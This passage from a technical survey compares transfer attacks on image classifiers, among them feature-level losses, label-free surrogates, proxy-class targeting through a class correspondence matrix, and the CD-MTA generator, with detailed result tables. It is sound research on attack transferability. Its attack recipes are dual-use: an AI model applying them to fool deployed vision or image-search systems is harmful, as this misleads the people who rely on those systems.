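On average, the two label-level attacks lowered the victims' accuracy by about 20 points, and the feature-level attacks lowered it by 40 to 50. The comparison doesn't include random noise. In CD-AP's tests, noise of the same budget changed 17% to 24% of ImageNet labels, so the label-level attacks may have done little better than noise here, though the bird, car and aircraft classifiers may be more or less sensitive to it.

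The results behind these averages differ widely between architectures. LTP left the ResNet-50 victims with 48 points less accuracy than CD-AP did, but the gap was 10 points on SE-ResNet-101 and only 4 on SENet154. On the SENet154 aircraft classifier, CD-AP was slightly stronger than both LTP and BIA, leaving an accuracy of 58.93% compared with 61.27% and 60.49%. Much of the feature-level objective's apparent advantage in this test therefore comes from the ResNet-50 victims. NAT's lead is also uneven, since LTP was stronger on ResNet-50.

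With the same surrogate, the gap between feature-level and label-level attacks was smaller on ImageNet victims. Across 16 convolutional networks, the share of changed labels was 59.2% for GAP, 60.9% for CD-AP, 64.8% for BIA and 71.5% for LTP. Across seven vision transformers, it was 16.0% for GAP, 17.9% for CD-AP, 18.9% for BIA and 15.5% for LTP, so LTP did worse than both label-level attacks. Features from a middle layer of VGG-16 seem to be a good target when the victim is a similar convolutional network but a poor one when it is a transformer.

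NAT reduced the average accuracy of the nine fine-grained classifiers to 17.97% with 10 attempts and 12.38% with 40. An image counts as fooled if any attempt succeeds, so these figures apply to an attacker who can query the victim classifier.

### A surrogate trained without labels

The surrogates in these comparisons all learned from labels, even when the loss did not use them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CDTA*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs without labels and attacked its features. They began with SimSiam, a method that makes two altered versions of the same photograph and trains the network to give them similar outputs:

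1. Crop, flip or blur the photograph at random, twice, to obtain x₁ and x₂.
2. Compute the outputs y₁ and y₂ of the network.
3. Feed y₁ to a small second network, which tries to predict y₂, and do the same in the other direction.
4. Update the weights to increase the cosine similarity between each prediction and the output it should match.

Some of the random changes in ordinary SimSiam training strongly alter a photograph's colours, for example by turning it grey. Li and colleagues left these changes out because they believed they upset the balance between texture and shape in what the network learns. They also placed a filter in front of the network during training to remove fine detail from the photographs, and took it out afterwards.

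CDTA doesn't train a generator. It computes a new perturbation for each image, in 30 steps, by raising

(sum over chosen layers l of ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖) − cosine of h(x) and h(x′)

Here h_l is the feature map of layer l in the label-free network and h is its final output. The sum covers the last layer of each of the first three groups of blocks. Each distance is divided by the size of the original feature map, so a layer with large values does not dominate the sum. Li and colleagues took this term from the Feature Distribution Attack and dropped the part that needs class labels. At every step they also randomly transform the image and blur the update.

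The attack was tested on four datasets, with four victim classifiers each, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. All 16 victims were trained from scratch, so none started with features from an ImageNet network. The table gives average attack success. TI-DIM perturbs each image separately using the cross-entropy loss, with blurred gradients and random resizing of the image. "RN" and "DA" are variants of BIA. RN randomly normalises the images, and DA weights features by attention. The last three rows use CDTA with surrogates trained in different ways.

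| Attack | Comic books | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 70.3% | 15.6% | 49.5% | 73.3% |
| CD-AP | 74.4% | 21.3% | 57.4% | 88.5% |
| BIA with RN | 61.8% | 17.8% | 42.5% | 82.7% |
| BIA with DA | 67.6% | 19.0% | 41.3% | 83.5% |
| CDTA, surrogate trained with labels | 66.6% | 11.3% | 64.8% | 79.5% |
| CDTA, ordinary SimSiam surrogate | 26.1% | 6.7% | 17.8% | 40.9% |
| CDTA, its own surrogate | 83.8% | 27.8% | 81.6% | 94.2% |

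CD-AP had a higher average than both versions of BIA on every dataset, whereas Nakka and Alahi found the opposite order. Differences in budgets, datasets and victims could explain this. Nakka and Alahi used victims supplied by Zhang and colleagues, while Li and colleagues trained their own.

Li and colleagues also used generators released by others, which were not all trained against the same surrogate, and blurred their outputs. *Cross-Domain Transferability* had found that blurring slightly weakens CD-AP against victims with ordinary training. For a generator trained on paintings, the success rate against a ResNet-152 fell from 98.9% to 93.6%. If blurring weakens BIA more than CD-AP, it could explain part of the reversal, but Li and colleagues do not compare the two methods with and without blurring.

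The last three rows show how much the surrogate's training matters. With the same objective and attack procedure, success on birds ranged from 17.8% with ordinary SimSiam to 81.6% with the modified training. That gap is larger than any between losses in Nakka and Alahi's averages. The ordinary SimSiam surrogate was the worst of the three on every dataset, so training without labels was not enough by itself. The modified training changed both the random alterations and the filter, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

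TI-DIM and CDTA can be compared when CDTA uses a surrogate trained with labels. Both then work image by image with an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, but TI-DIM attacks the class scores and CDTA attacks features. CDTA was better on birds and food, and TI-DIM was better on comic books and flowers. These results don't support a general advantage for feature-level losses, though the attacks also differ in step size, number of steps and blurring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

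### Separating the objective from the rest of the attack

NAT's results show that transfer can vary considerably even when the form of the loss stays the same. Its 20 top-ranked generators each attacked one channel of the same VGG-16 layer, and the average share of labels they changed across 41 ImageNet networks ranged from 43.4% to 64.4%. LTP, which used the whole layer, reached 44.6%. The weakest of the 20 attacked channel 241, whose circular pattern closely resembles the one that LTP and BIA produce.

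NAT's lead over LTP therefore depends on the search for good channels as well as on the loss. The network used to rank the channels also matters. When Nakka and Alahi allowed 40 attempts, the average accuracy of the fine-grained victims was 9.5% if they ranked the channels on ResNet-152 and 14.6% if they used only the surrogate. They warn that the 9.5% may be partly due to the victims also having ResNet-type architectures.

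Wang and colleagues ran a broader benchmark in 2026, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. Their baseline was MI-FGSM, an iterative attack on cross-entropy that carries part of each step's gradient over to the next. It succeeded on 38.3% of images, averaged over 13 networks that included the surrogate and five defences.

Replacing cross-entropy with a loss on intermediate features had very uneven effects. The NAA attack, which weights each feature by its estimated contribution to the surrogate's output, reached 40.5%. BFA, which is designed to suppress features specific to the surrogate, reached about 71%. Several of the feature-based losses in the benchmark still depend on the surrogate's class list because they use gradients of the class scores to determine which features matter.

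Changing how the attack processes the image was at least as effective as changing the loss. DIM keeps cross-entropy but randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient step, and it reached 49.6%. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, reached 91.2%, well above every alternative loss in the benchmark. Attacks such as CDTA combine a new loss with random transformations and blurring, so much of their success may come from the transformations and blurring.

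Among generators, Wang and colleagues found that CD-AP, which uses class scores, and LTP, which uses features, had the highest success rates on ordinary convolutional networks. They also found that several newer attacks failed to beat older ones under equal conditions, which they attribute partly to unfair comparisons in the original papers. All their victim classifiers used ImageNet's labels, so the ranking may be different for classifiers of birds or aircraft. The ChexNet experiment gives the most direct evidence for a feature-level loss when the label sets are disjoint, but the lead over cross-entropy nearly disappeared when the generator was trained on paintings.

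## Targeting an unseen class through a related known class

An untargeted feature-level loss only has to push an image away from its original features, but a targeted loss also needs something to push the image towards. If the surrogate has no spider class, it has no "spider" logit for the attacker to raise.

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues proposed targeting a related class that the surrogate has, which they call a proxy class. If the victim tends to label pictures of insects "spider", the attacker perturbs the photograph towards "insect" on the surrogate and hopes that the victim will label it "spider".

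### The class correspondence matrix

To find proxy classes, the attacker sends the victim ordinary, unaltered images from the surrogate's own dataset and records the labels that come back. The results form a class correspondence matrix. For a surrogate class a and a victim class b, we can write its entry as

C(a, b) = share of the images of class a that the victim labels b

To target class t, the attacker looks for a surrogate class a with a high C(a, t). Suppose the attacker sends the victim 50 pictures each of insects, boats and fruit, and the victim labels 30 of the insects, two of the boats and one of the fruits "spider". Of the three, "insect" is then the best proxy for "spider".

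The victim assigns one of its own labels to every picture, so a victim without a boat class still gives pictures of boats some other label. This makes the matrix possible, but a high entry may only reflect the lack of a better label.

Inkawhich and colleagues found that most of the strong correspondences were intuitive. They suggest that some come from coarse features, such as the hard shells and thin jointed legs of beetles and spiders, and others from fine textures, such as the scaly skin of lizards and snakes. The pattern was similar for three victim architectures trained on the same data, so an attacker would not need a new matrix if only the victim's architecture changed.

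Building the matrix requires queries, so the method is not a pure transfer attack. The attacker needs only the predicted labels and collects them once, before altering any image. In their largest experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues passed the whole ImageNet validation set of 50,000 photographs through a victim. They describe the number of queries needed as small, but did not test how few would be enough. They suggest that an attentive attacker might guess the correspondences without any queries. That attacker would still need to know the victim's class list.

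### Two ways to push towards the proxy

Inkawhich and colleagues compared two attacks. The Targeted Momentum Iterative Method (TMIM) uses the surrogate's class scores. With a as the proxy class and p_a as the surrogate's softmax probability for it, TMIM solves

minimise −log p_a(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the proxy class in place of the desired one, and the steps use momentum as in MI-FGSM.

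The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) uses intermediate layers, through the same kind of auxiliary network g_{l,a} as in Inkawhich and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements. It maximises the average, over the chosen layers, of

g_{l,a}(f_l(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

under the same budget. The first term is the estimated probability that the altered image's features come from the proxy class. It addresses an objection raised in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), which argues that intermediate features transfer well but are not sensitive enough to the target label to produce a targeted error. The auxiliary network ties the features to a class, at the price of needing labelled images of the proxy class.

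The second term rewards any change to the feature map, measured relative to its original size. Its weight η is only one millionth for ResNet-50 and one hundred-thousandth for DenseNet-121. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, where Inkawhich and colleagues introduced FDA, adding this term still raised targeted success from 15.5% to 29.0% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the victim. This is probably because the first term's gradient almost vanishes once the auxiliary network is nearly certain. If each step then uses only the sign of the gradient, even a very small second term can determine whether pixel values go up or down.

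The original FDA attacked one layer. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to several layers and also tested it on networks with partly overlapping labels. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a DenseNet-121 victim, both trained on ImageNet, using five layers instead of one raised targeted success from 19.4% to 38.6%. Adding the cross-entropy loss on the class scores raised it to 57.9%. The 2021 attack on unseen classes leaves out cross-entropy; Inkawhich and colleagues argue that the surrogate's exact class boundaries are irrelevant to a victim with different classes.

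### Tests on disjoint parts of ImageNet

For their main experiments, Inkawhich and colleagues combined ImageNet classes into 30 groups of five. The "small vehicle" group contains station wagons, convertibles, jeeps, pickups and sports cars, while "large vehicle" contains ambulances, school buses, snowploughs, tow trucks and trailer trucks. They trained the surrogates on 15 groups and the victims on the other 15, so surrogates and victims shared no classes or training images.

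The groups were divided between the surrogates and the victims in two ways. In the easier test, both sides had some kind of dog, cat and road vehicle. In the harder test, the surrogates had all four groups of dogs, while the victims had both groups of cats and both groups of road vehicles.

In each test, they computed the perturbations jointly on two surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, with 10 steps and a budget of 16/255. They chose FDA's layers by attacking one surrogate from the other, which required no further queries to the victims. The six victims differed in architecture, and their accuracies ranged from 93.6% to 96.8%. They started only from images that the victim labelled correctly and that did not belong to the desired class, which left about 3,300 images per victim and class pair.

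The table gives averages over the six victims in the easier test. The last column counts every wrong label caused by FDA, including the desired one. Mustelids are weasels, otters and their relatives.

| Desired class | Proxy class | Targeted success, TMIM | Targeted success, FDA | Error rate, FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (terrier or retriever) | spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| large vehicle | small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
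| snake | lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| big cat | house cat | 11.3% | 54.1% | 74.1% |
| beetle | insect | 8.1% | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| crab | turtle | 6.6% | 25.1% | 62.3% |
| crab | fish | 5.8% | 25.0% | 61.3% |
| monkey | mustelid | 4.5% | 13.7% | 63.4% |
| clothing | musical instrument | 8.0% | 8.9% | 42.5% |
| beetle | spider | 2.5% | 5.7% | 45.9% |
| large vehicle | boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |

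The success of the two attacks on "large vehicle" depended heavily on the proxy. With "small vehicle" as the proxy, FDA caused an error rate of 75.8% and moved 65.3% of the images into "large vehicle". If the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the 14 other classes, only 5.4% of the images would have received that label. With "boat" as the proxy, FDA reached 2.1%, below the 4.3% expected from an even spread. Both attacks targeted the same victims, so a general tendency to label disturbed images "large vehicle" cannot explain the 65.3%.

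Success also varied between victim models. FDA, using "small vehicle" as the known class, reached the desired class on 48.8% of images against ResNet-152 and 83.4% against DenseNet-169. DenseNet-169 is closely related to one of the surrogates, but the rate was still 76.5% against VGG-19, which is not.

The figure for dogs is the highest in the table partly because Inkawhich and colleagues counted either of two victim classes as a success. This suits an attacker who only wants the victim to classify an image as a dog, but the figure is not comparable with the others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which attacks image-search services, reports two separate rates. If the target is "hen", the stricter rate counts only hens, and the looser rate also counts other birds and objects with hen-like shapes, textures or colours.

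In the harder test, FDA's best result was 44.8%, for "large vehicle" through "train", followed by 44.4% for "spider" through "insect". Its average over the ten pairs was 21.1%, compared with 32.5% over the eleven pairs of the easier test. TMIM averaged 5.2% in the harder test and 7.3% in the easier one. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller conceptual overlap between the two sides, which probably leaves fewer shared features to exploit.

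Two pairs appeared in both tests and had low success rates each time. FDA reached "large vehicle" through "boat" on 2.1% and 6.3% of images, and "clothing" through "musical instrument" on 8.9% and 8.2%. The pairs themselves seem to be the cause, because the networks and most of the other classes differed between the tests.

Inkawhich and colleagues compare their best results with the roughly 50% success rate of strong targeted attacks between ImageNet networks with identical classes. This comparison favors the proxy method because their victims had 15 broad classes, rather than the 1,000 narrow classes of an ordinary ImageNet victim. An altered image could land in any of five ImageNet classes and still count as a success.

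### From ImageNet to Places365

A larger experiment avoids this problem and also uses two separately collected datasets. The victims were three networks trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, and the surrogates were three ImageNet networks, attacked jointly at the same budget. Inkawhich and colleagues selected 20 promising pairs from the correspondence matrix. In eight pairs, both datasets contain the same class, such as "carousel" or "volcano". In the other twelve, the proxy is only related to the desired scene, as with a coral reef for the deep ocean or a four-poster bed for a bedchamber.

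The averages below follow from the paper's results for the individual pairs.

| | Eight shared classes | Twelve unshared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average targeted success, TMIM | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Average targeted success, FDA | 43.7% | 26.4% |
| Lowest, FDA | 20.9% (barn) | 6.6% (hot spring through geyser) |
| Highest, FDA | 80.8% (shoe shop) | 59.5% (campsite through mountain tent) |

With 365 classes, the chance rate is 0.27%, so even the weakest of these FDA results is far above it. Results averaged about 17 points higher when the surrogate's classes included the desired class, but the ranges with and without it overlap widely. For example, a surrogate trained on barns did worse on "barn" than a surrogate trained on mountain tents did on "campsite".

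Closeness in meaning was a poor guide to success. "Prison" and "beacon" are nearly synonymous with "jail cell" and "lighthouse", yet FDA made the classifier predict those scenes for only 19.5% and 12.7% of images. The rate was 55.3% for "four-poster bed" and "bedchamber", although one is an object and the other a room. One possible reason is that an ImageNet class usually centres on an object, and a scene classifier may give that object more weight in some scenes than in others. An attacker who chose proxies by their names could therefore easily pick poor ones.

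### Limits of the evidence

These pairs were all among the most promising in the matrix. In the easier ImageNet test, they covered nine of the victims' 15 classes, leaving out butterflies, fungi, trains, big game, sports balls and computers. In the Places365 test, they covered 20 of 365 scenes. The averages therefore apply only to selected targets, not to a class that an attacker picks without first looking at the matrix.

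Even among the selected pairs, strong correspondence did not guarantee success. The matrix records how the victim labels a clear photograph of a boat, whereas the attack adds a faint pattern to a photograph of something else. The victim may classify boats as "large vehicle" because of their overall shape, and a perturbation of 16/255 may be too faint to reproduce that shape. If so, correspondences based on texture should be easier to exploit than those based on shape, but the experiments do not test this.

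Inkawhich and colleagues also suggest that reliable success requires strong correspondence, and give targeting "big game" through "bird" as a hopeless case. This is plausible, but they report no attacks on weakly related pairs. Such attacks would also show how much better it is to choose a proxy with the matrix than at random.

The success rate also depends on the starting image. When targeting "snake" through "lizard", FDA succeeded on 84% of monkey photographs but only 32% of clothing photographs. For "beetle" through "insect", success ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. No starting class was best for every pair. An attacker could exploit these differences only if they can choose which photograph to alter.

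TMIM's poor results may be due more to the short run than to its use of class scores. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that simple targeted attacks look weak mainly because researchers stop them after a few steps. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports an example with two ImageNet networks and a loss that directly raises the logit of the requested class, in which the success rate rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300.

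Inkawhich and colleagues ran both TMIM and FDA for 10 steps. A longer run might have improved either attack, but it might also have fitted TMIM's perturbations more closely to a proxy class that the victim does not have. Besides using features, FDA had the advantages of extra networks trained to recognise the proxy class and a search for the best layers. FDA performed much better than TMIM in these runs, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from replacing class scores with features.

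### Starting a query-based search

An attacker who can query the victim for each image can start with the proxy attack and then refine the result. Inkawhich and colleagues ran 10 steps of TMIM or FDA on the surrogates, then switched to Random Gradient-Free search (RGF), which estimates the victim's gradient from its responses to small random changes in the image. They allowed up to 5,000 queries per image. Estimating the gradient this way normally requires the victim's scores, whereas the correspondence matrix requires only labels.

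Each cell below gives targeted success after 0, 500 and 1,000 queries, averaged over the six victims. The first two pairs come from the easier test and the last two from the harder one.

| Desired class through proxy | RGF alone | TMIM, then RGF | FDA, then RGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| large vehicle through small vehicle | 0 / 4 / 17% | 6 / 20 / 42% | 65 / 80 / 88% |
| snake through lizard | 0 / 14 / 41% | 12 / 36 / 61% | 56 / 76 / 86% |
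| mustelid through monkey | 0 / 12 / 30% | 9 / 31 / 55% | 24 / 61 / 81% |
| house cat through spaniel | 0 / 15 / 43% | 5 / 21 / 45% | 22 / 55 / 76% |

When the search started from FDA's perturbation, queries helped most for the two pairs in the table where the transfer attack alone succeeded least often. For mustelids, 1,000 queries raised success from 24% to 81%, compared with 30% for the search alone. The perturbation had evidently moved many images close to the desired class but not across the boundary. TMIM was a less reliable start, and for house cats it added only two points after 1,000 queries.

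FDA had already succeeded on at least 22% of images for all eight pairs in this experiment. The experiment did not include targeting "large vehicle" through "boat", so it does not show whether queries can make up for a bad proxy.

### Later uses of proxies

Later work has adapted the idea of a stand-in target to other problems. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) deals with victims that return only a label. Its attack searches for the direction in which the victim's boundary is closest, using a surrogate's gradients to guide the search. The surrogate may assign a different class from the victim along the same direction, so the attack gives the surrogate its own target for each image:

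1. Find how far the image must move along the current direction before the victim gives the desired label.
2. Move the image slightly further than that, and use the surrogate's label at that point as the surrogate's target.
3. If that label is still the image's correct class, search along the direction for the first point where the surrogate gives a wrong label, and use that label instead.

This method chooses a proxy from the surrogate's response to the altered image, so it doesn't rely on how the victim labels clean photographs. But it needs queries for every image, and the surrogate and victim appear to share a class list.

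*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) uses sample images and captions as proxies, rather than classes. The attacker knows the general target concept but not the exact caption or search query that the victim will compare with the altered image. In the main experiments, the proxy samples and the true targets came from the same dataset or category, so the results do not measure transfer to a new dataset. The paper warns that samples collected from the web or generated may differ from the victim's data.

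All these methods need something related to the target that the surrogate can already recognise or the attacker can collect in advance. Gonçalves and colleagues removed the need for a proxy class by giving their generator a single example image of the desired class.

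## Targeting an unseen class through one example image

A proxy class helps only if the surrogate was trained on a class close to the one the attacker wants. An attacker with a photograph of an indigo bunting can instead look for a perturbation that gives a different photograph a feature map similar to the bunting's in the surrogate.

Gonçalves and colleagues built their method, Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA), on this idea. "Multi-targeted" means that one trained generator can target any class, whereas most targeted generators work for only one class and must be retrained for each new one.

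### From two images to one perturbation

The generator receives a source image x_s, which the attacker wants the victim to mislabel, and a target image x_t, which shows the desired class. With images of 224 × 224 pixels, it works as follows:

1. An encoder with three convolutional layers turns each image into a feature map of 56 × 56 positions and 256 channels. The same encoder processes both images, so their features are comparable.
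2. A feature injection module merges the target's features into the source's, position by position.
3. A decoder enlarges the merged map to the size of the image and outputs the noise.
4. The procedure adds the noise to the source image, blurs the sum to improve transfer, and clips every pixel value to within 16/255 of the source. The result is the altered image x_s′.

The injection module uses SPADE, a normalisation layer borrowed from image synthesis. At each position, SPADE rescales the source's features z_s to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the channels. Two small convolutional layers then compute a scale γ and an offset β from the target's features, which gives

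new z_s = γ · (z_s − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

Both γ and β have a separate value at every position, so if the bunting's beak is in the upper left of the target image, the module can write beak features into the same part of the source's map. Gonçalves and colleagues preferred SPADE to AdaIN, another normalisation layer, because SPADE preserves this spatial information.

The generator has its own encoder, so the attacker needs the surrogate only during training.

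### Two losses without class labels

The main loss compares the surrogate's feature maps for the altered image and the target image:

feature loss = 1 − cosine of f_l(x_s′) and f_l(x_t)

CD-MTA uses the same cosine as BIA, but to move an altered image's features towards those of another image instead of away from those of the original. Layer l is the surrogate's last layer with 14 × 14 positions, the resolution that did best in the layer test. The formula contains no logit or class name, so an attacker can compute it for classes that the surrogate lacks.

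Earlier targeted attacks seldom compared feature maps this directly. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, a single target image is usually a poor guide to its class because its content lies in particular places. Suppose one channel responds to beaks and its map has four positions, with the values (5, 0, 0, 0) for the target image. An altered image with the values (2, 0, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the target, while one with (0, 0, 0, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0, although it contains the same trace of a beak in a different corner.

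Some attacks avoid having to match feature positions by averaging each channel over all positions. Others, such as the Feature Distribution Attack, avoid it by training an auxiliary network for each class. CD-MTA keeps the positions and gives the generator the target image's layout, so the generator can place features such as a beak where they appear in the target.

The second loss uses the generator's own encoder E:

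reconstruction loss = 1 − cosine of E(x_s′) and E(x_t)

Clipping keeps the altered image visually close to the source, while the feature loss trains the network to give it encoder features similar to the target's. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction loss and ten times the feature loss. The reconstruction loss updates only the injection module and the decoder. Gonçalves and colleagues found that when it also updated the encoder, the encoder failed to learn to extract features from the target images.

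Neither loss uses labels, but preparing the training data did. Gonçalves and colleagues trained on 200 ImageNet classes that GAKer's developers had selected, kept the 325 images in each class with the lowest classification loss, and paired every source image with a target image from a different class. An attacker might manage with unlabelled photographs, but the experiments do not test this.

### How earlier generators receive the desired class

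The three methods that Gonçalves and colleagues used for comparison specify the desired class in different ways.

| Method | What the generator receives | What the input depends on |
|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | the class label | a fixed list of classes |
| CGNC | CLIP's encoding of the class name | a name for the class |
| GAKer | an image, processed by the surrogate | the surrogate's late layers |
| CD-MTA | an image, processed by the generator's encoder | an example image |

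C-GSP can only target classes on its list, so Gonçalves and colleagues left it out of the tests on other datasets.

CGNC can accept any phrase, including "a photo of an indigo bunting", and CLIP may well encode what that bird looks like. But the generator learned what perturbation to produce for each phrase from the surrogate's class scores, and it was trained on only 200 phrases. Fang and colleagues, who developed CGNC, had introduced text because a class label alone contains no information about what the class looks like. Their cross-domain test used everyday photographs and comics as source images, with eight target classes and an ImageNet victim. Changing the source images reduced success to varying degrees, but the surrogate still had an output for every target class.

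GAKer also starts from an example image, but it feeds the image to the surrogate and uses features from near the output. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that this largely explains why GAKer can target ImageNet classes it wasn't trained on, since the surrogate had already been trained on them. GAKer's design also limits it to one surrogate, while CD-MTA can train against several at once. Using VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together raised CD-MTA's average success rate by about 10 points on new ImageNet classes and by 4 to 5 points on fine-grained datasets.

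Liu, Peng and colleagues make the related criticism that most multi-target generators encode the target label as a one-dimensional list of numbers, which loses fine visual detail and leads the generator to overfit to features specific to one model.

### Success on victims trained on other datasets

In the main test, the generator and the surrogate were trained on ImageNet, and the victims on seven other datasets. The table gives the targeted success rate as a percentage, averaged over all the victim's classes. For birds, aircraft and cars, the ranges cover three victims: ResNet-50, SENet154 and SE-ResNet-101. The ranges for CGNC and GAKer also cover all three surrogates.

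| Victim's dataset | Chance, 1/K | CD-MTA, VGG-19 surrogate | CD-MTA, ResNet-50 surrogate | CD-MTA, DenseNet-121 surrogate | CGNC | GAKer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 0.50 | 5.91–10.77 | 8.37–10.68 | 10.75–12.84 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.45–1.55 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 1.00 | 5.27–16.63 | 10.45–21.11 | 12.98–20.16 | 1.71–1.81 | 0.57–1.18 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.51 | 4.83–14.66 | 8.87–17.12 | 12.39–18.73 | 0.55–0.58 | 0.16–0.48 |
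| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 4.26 | 4.02 | 2.92 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.79–0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.00 | 13.09 | 11.76 | 8.95 | 8.51–9.93 | 3.60–5.00 |
| STL-10 | 10.00 | 5.80 | 6.69 | 6.65 | 9.83–10.36 | 3.90–4.80 |
| SVHN | 10.00 | 16.56 | 19.26 | 15.72 | 9.81–9.89 | 2.00–2.80 |

The evidence is strongest for the fine-grained datasets. If the victim's predictions did not depend on the example image, the success rate could be at most 1/(K − 1), or 0.503% for birds. CD-MTA's success rates on birds range from almost 12 to about 25 times that figure. The example image therefore influenced which of the 200 species the victim predicted, although neither the generator nor the surrogate had trained on the victim's dataset. The attack still failed on most images, and its highest success rate on any of the seven datasets was 21.11%, for aircraft.

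DenseNet-121 was the best surrogate for these datasets, averaging 14.7% across the nine victims, compared with 12.2% for ResNet-50 and 8.6% for VGG-19. The three networks ranked in the same order when Inkawhich and colleagues attacked their intermediate layers on ImageNet.

SENet154 was the easiest architecture to target, at 15.8% on average, compared with about 10% for each of the other two. This is surprising, because SENet154 victims resisted untargeted feature-level attacks better than ResNet-50 victims did in Nakka and Alahi's comparison. An architecture that resists untargeted attacks better is evidently not always harder to target.

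Results on the ten-class victims are mixed. The success rate could be at most 11.1% if the example image had no influence on the victim's answer. All three SVHN results exceed this, so the digit in the example image did influence the answer. Two of the three CIFAR-10 results also exceed it, but only slightly. CD-MTA's 8.95% on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-121 surrogate would arise without any steering if the victim mislabelled 81% of the altered images, and its 6.65% on STL-10 would if the victim mislabelled 60%. Much lower error rates would indicate some steering, but the paper does not report the victims' error rates.

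On STL-10, CD-MTA also scored below CGNC with every surrogate, which contradicts the paper's general claim of significantly better results than earlier methods. The conclusion cites an advantage of up to 17.26% in cross-domain attacks, which is the gap between CD-MTA and GAKer on SVHN, where GAKer reached only 2.00%. The gap between CD-MTA and CGNC on the same victim was 9.39 points.

CGNC's scores are close to 1/K on six of the seven datasets, which implies that the requested class had almost no effect on the victim model's prediction. The perturbations may still have caused many wrong labels.

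The aircraft scores are harder to explain. If the requested class had no effect on the victim's predictions, the score could reach 1.01%, yet CGNC scored between 1.71% and 1.81% for all nine combinations of surrogate and victim. Transfer usually varies more between pairs of networks, as it does in CD-MTA's results, so an undocumented detail of the test seems a likelier cause than a slight ability to target aircraft classes.

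On birds, GAKer exceeded 0.503% in seven of nine combinations, and its highest score was three times that figure. This suggests that it extracted some useful information from the example it was given, although Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that earlier methods could not extract any. Late-layer features of an ImageNet surrogate therefore seem to carry a little information about bird species, though far less than CD-MTA uses. ImageNet includes a number of bird classes, which may have helped.

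Gonçalves and colleagues attribute CD-MTA's success to spatial information, which lets the generator locate the important parts of the target image. The SVHN results fit this explanation. Digits cropped from house numbers sit near the centre of every image, so a pattern copied from one image lands in the right place on another. Objects in CIFAR-10 vary more in position and shape.

The difference in image size may also matter. The generator learned from 224-pixel images, for which the encoder produces a 56 × 56 map. For a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, the same layers produce an 8 × 8 map. But image size cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack did worse on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10, even though STL-10 images are three times as wide.

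The victims for the coarse-grained datasets came from a public collection of small models. In the method's code repository, *Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA)* by tgoncalv, the fine-grained victims load separately published weights labelled "DCL". If those weights started from an ImageNet network, the fine-grained victims had more in common with the surrogates than you would expect from their datasets.

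### The 800 held-out ImageNet classes

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the generator on the 800 ImageNet classes left out of its training, using only images from those classes as sources and targets. They attacked nine victims, including the surrogate. The averages below, in percent, are calculated from the results for the other eight. If the target image had no effect on a victim's predictions, its average would be at most about 0.13%.

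| Surrogate | C-GSP | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 28.5 |

CD-MTA beat GAKer on every victim, but its success depended heavily on the victim's architecture. It reached the requested class on 41% to 48% of images against EfficientNet but only 4% to 11% against Inception-v3. Rates against the two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT, were also fairly low, between 6% and 15%.

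CD-MTA reached the requested class on 53% to 63% of images when tested on the surrogate. Attacks on class scores have near-perfect success on their surrogates, but CD-MTA keeps far more of its success on another network. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, success fell only from 63.31% to 56.90% when the victim was the deeper ResNet-152. The iterative attack tested by Naseer and colleagues hardly ever reached its target on a second network, although its surrogate and victim were less alike than two ResNets.

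The surrogate was trained on these classes, which its 1,000 logits all covered, although the generator was not. The surrogate's middle layers had to develop features that distinguish the classes, and the feature loss passed some of that information to the generator. The paper's statement that CD-MTA uses no pretrained information about the target class is therefore too strong for this experiment.

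Gonçalves and colleagues raise the same objection to GAKer, because it runs the "unknown" target image through the full ImageNet surrogate during the attack. CD-MTA depends less on the surrogate, because it uses it only in training and only on images of the 200 training classes. Training the surrogate on those 200 classes alone would remove the remaining overlap.

### Which loss does the work

Gonçalves and colleagues measured each loss's contribution by training a version of the generator without it. Without the feature loss, targeted success on the 800 classes never exceeded 0.72%. Without the reconstruction loss, success usually fell by a few points or less. The table gives examples from ImageNet, birds and cars.

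| Surrogate | Victim | Feature loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152, ImageNet | 27.19% | 30.32% |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT, ImageNet | 7.89% | 15.09% |
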